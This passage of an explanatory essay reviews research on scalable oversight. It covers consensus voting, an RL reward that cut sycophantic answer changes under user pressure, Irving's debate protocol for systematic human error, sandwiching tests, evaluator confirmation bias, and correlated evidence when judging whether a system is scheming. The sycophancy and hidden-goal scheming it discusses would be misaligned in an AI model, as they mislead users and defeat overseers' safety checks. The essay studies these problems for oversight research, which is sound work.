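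Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, did ask for predictions. They collected 125 votes per question from five open models and found that no voting method consistently beat a single answer. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. This is probably due in large part to the exam's rule of accepting only questions that leading models got wrong, which means the opposite of models' answers to its yes-or-no questions will often be correct.

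The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying correct answers. The group seldom included the informed minority that the method depends on, so the results don't show how it would work with a panel of physicians who have read different research and treated different patients.

A related method did better on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that choosing a model's "surprisingly likely" answers raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Many of these falsehoods have well-documented corrections, so a model's training text may contain the equivalent of an informed minority.

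Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, turned the idea into a training reward. A model answers the same true-or-false question several times and predicts each time how its other answers will divide. Part of the reward for each answer is

log(actual share of that answer / predicted share)

With the earlier figures of 65% and 75%, "true" would earn log(65/75) = −0.14 and "false" would earn log(35/25) = +0.34. The rest of the reward is for accurate predictions. After training, the model changed its answer 4% of the time when a user pressured it, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

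This is evidence about behaviour, and the training used no human labels. But Mytsyk and colleagues note that the reward depends on the model's beliefs, which may be false. It can encourage a model to keep to facts it has learned, but a misconception from pretraining would probably remain.

### Supervision that allows for human error

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) takes a different approach. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them.

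Irving, who works at UK AISI, describes an ideal procedure (M) that breaks a hard question into many smaller ones, has a human (H) answer them, and combines the answers. Running M in full would be impractical, so the debaters argue about which parts matter and H answers only a few questions. This is safe only if M would have reached a safe conclusion from H's answers.

Asking more questions cancels out H's random errors but not consistent ones, so where H is consistently wrong, M has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving therefore looks for a method that is safe whenever the following holds:

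share of questions on which H is wrong ≤ ε

The symbol ε stands for a small number, such as 1%. Nobody has to know which questions H gets wrong.

Irving builds in this allowance through a debate in which Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace H's answers to them with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size.

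Suppose the year is 2019, ε is 1%, and Alice defends a chatbot's advice that a Black patient's kidneys work too well for a transplant referral. Her argument relies on specialists' belief in the race multiplier. If questions about the multiplier make up 0.2% of all medical questions, Bob can mark every one, and her argument fails. She would need another argument that he could not also undermine within the 1% limit, perhaps one based on measuring the patient's kidney function directly.

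The protection depends on which questions are used to calculate the specialists' error rate. Specialists might be wrong about only 1% of the questions that patients normally ask, but debaters trained to win could steer towards that 1%. The specialists might then be wrong about half of the questions that reach them. A developer can observe what debaters ask but may not know the normal mix of questions.

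A complete list of Bob's marks would also be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking it whether it would reject each question. The developer could sample questions to check that Cliff stays within the limit. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how well the protocol would work for debaters with limited computing power.

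### How large should the allowance be?

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what ε should be. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replied with two suggestions. Developers could sometimes get more accurate answers from larger teams with more expertise and time, then use those answers to estimate how often H is wrong. This would also require knowing the mix of questions, which he conceded is hard. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He admitted this option "isn't amazing".

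Better-resourced teams would expose oversights and some outdated beliefs, as the kidney task force did. But if the larger team shared H's misconception, it would agree with H and the estimate of ε would be too low. Outcome labels could reveal some of the remaining errors. The other proposal measures how much error a developer can protect against, and people may be wrong more often than that.

Dai also worried that the protocol might stop Alice from winning even when she is right. He imagined replacing H with an infallible source that knows whether any program will stop running. If the debate is about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob can reject every relevant one. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without help. Irving's reply did not address this example.

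The same problem could arise with most specialised medical claims. Only a small share of medical questions are about any one drug, so Bob could often reject everything the specialists know about it. A developer could limit the total to questions about that drug, but would then need a separate estimate of how often specialists are wrong about it.

### Tests in which experts supply the truth

Researchers often test oversight methods with an experiment called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then judge how well they did. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from Cotra in which people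 with no medical training try to make a model give sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

This is a good test of whether a method can make up for missing expertise, but it cannot reveal an error that the experts share, because their verdict is the standard. In 2019, for example, experts would have marked down a group that got a model to drop the kidney multiplier. Bowman and colleagues describe the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision, which is reasonable only where the experts are right.

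Their own experiment used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. When they could talk to an unreliable AI assistant, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and offered a less encouraging explanation for part of this success. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the assistant, and accuracy was highest when participants had sent none. This suggests they answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. The pattern did not appear with the stories, where participants had little prior knowledge.

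A simple calculation shows how such a strategy could look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest, for a score of 47.5%. A model gets 65% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else, together they score

30% + 0.7 × 65% = 75.5%

The person and the model together score higher than either does alone, although the person has caught no errors on unfamiliar questions. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the same strategy raises the score only to 99.3%. The gain comes from questions that the person can answer and the model gets wrong, so it shrinks as models improve.

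### Evaluators who grew more confident in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to check.

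Participants with the suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those without got 74%. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. After their research, participants' confidence in the model's answer rose on average, even when it was wrong, although it rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Some participants said they concluded that the model was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Subject experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

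The participants were not experts, the model is now old, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to stronger oversight methods. Still, the experiment suggests that giving ordinary raters more time and a search engine may help less when they have already seen a confident answer from a model they expect to be right. A developer could hide which answer the model favours or ask raters to record their own answer before seeing the model's.

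### Evidence that shares a flaw

A developer can check each judgment carefully and still make mistakes when combining them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make this argument about research into whether AI systems are safe in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026). They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, treating them as independent produces far too much confidence.

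Suppose the odds that the system is safe are even at first, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is not. Ten independent papers would raise the odds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If the papers overlap so completely that together they provide no more evidence than one, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%, and treating the papers as independent would overstate the probability that the system is safe even if no individual paper is wrong.

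Bowkis and colleagues trace such overlap to shared research methods, AI systems with the same training, and human reviewers with the same biases. A similar problem arises when ten physicians approve a dose because they all learned it from the same guideline.

Irving co-wrote this paper, which concludes that existing oversight methods, including debate, do not handle the problem satisfactorily. His 2025 protocol lets Bob choose errors that occur together, but it treats each human answer as either right or wrong. A safety assessment has to combine many uncertain judgments, and it may be hard to tell how they are related.

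Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap among ten AI judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Ten judges are therefore worth 10/2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. With the same correlation, a hundred would be worth about 4.6, and adding more would never bring the total to five. In up to 28% of comparisons between AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only if the researchers ignored the shared errors.

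Hossain and colleagues found that the best voting method depended on whether most judges or only a minority shared an error. They recommend using trusted examples to choose a method before applying it to new data. A developer could compare majority and surprisingly popular votes this way on medical questions with known patient outcomes.
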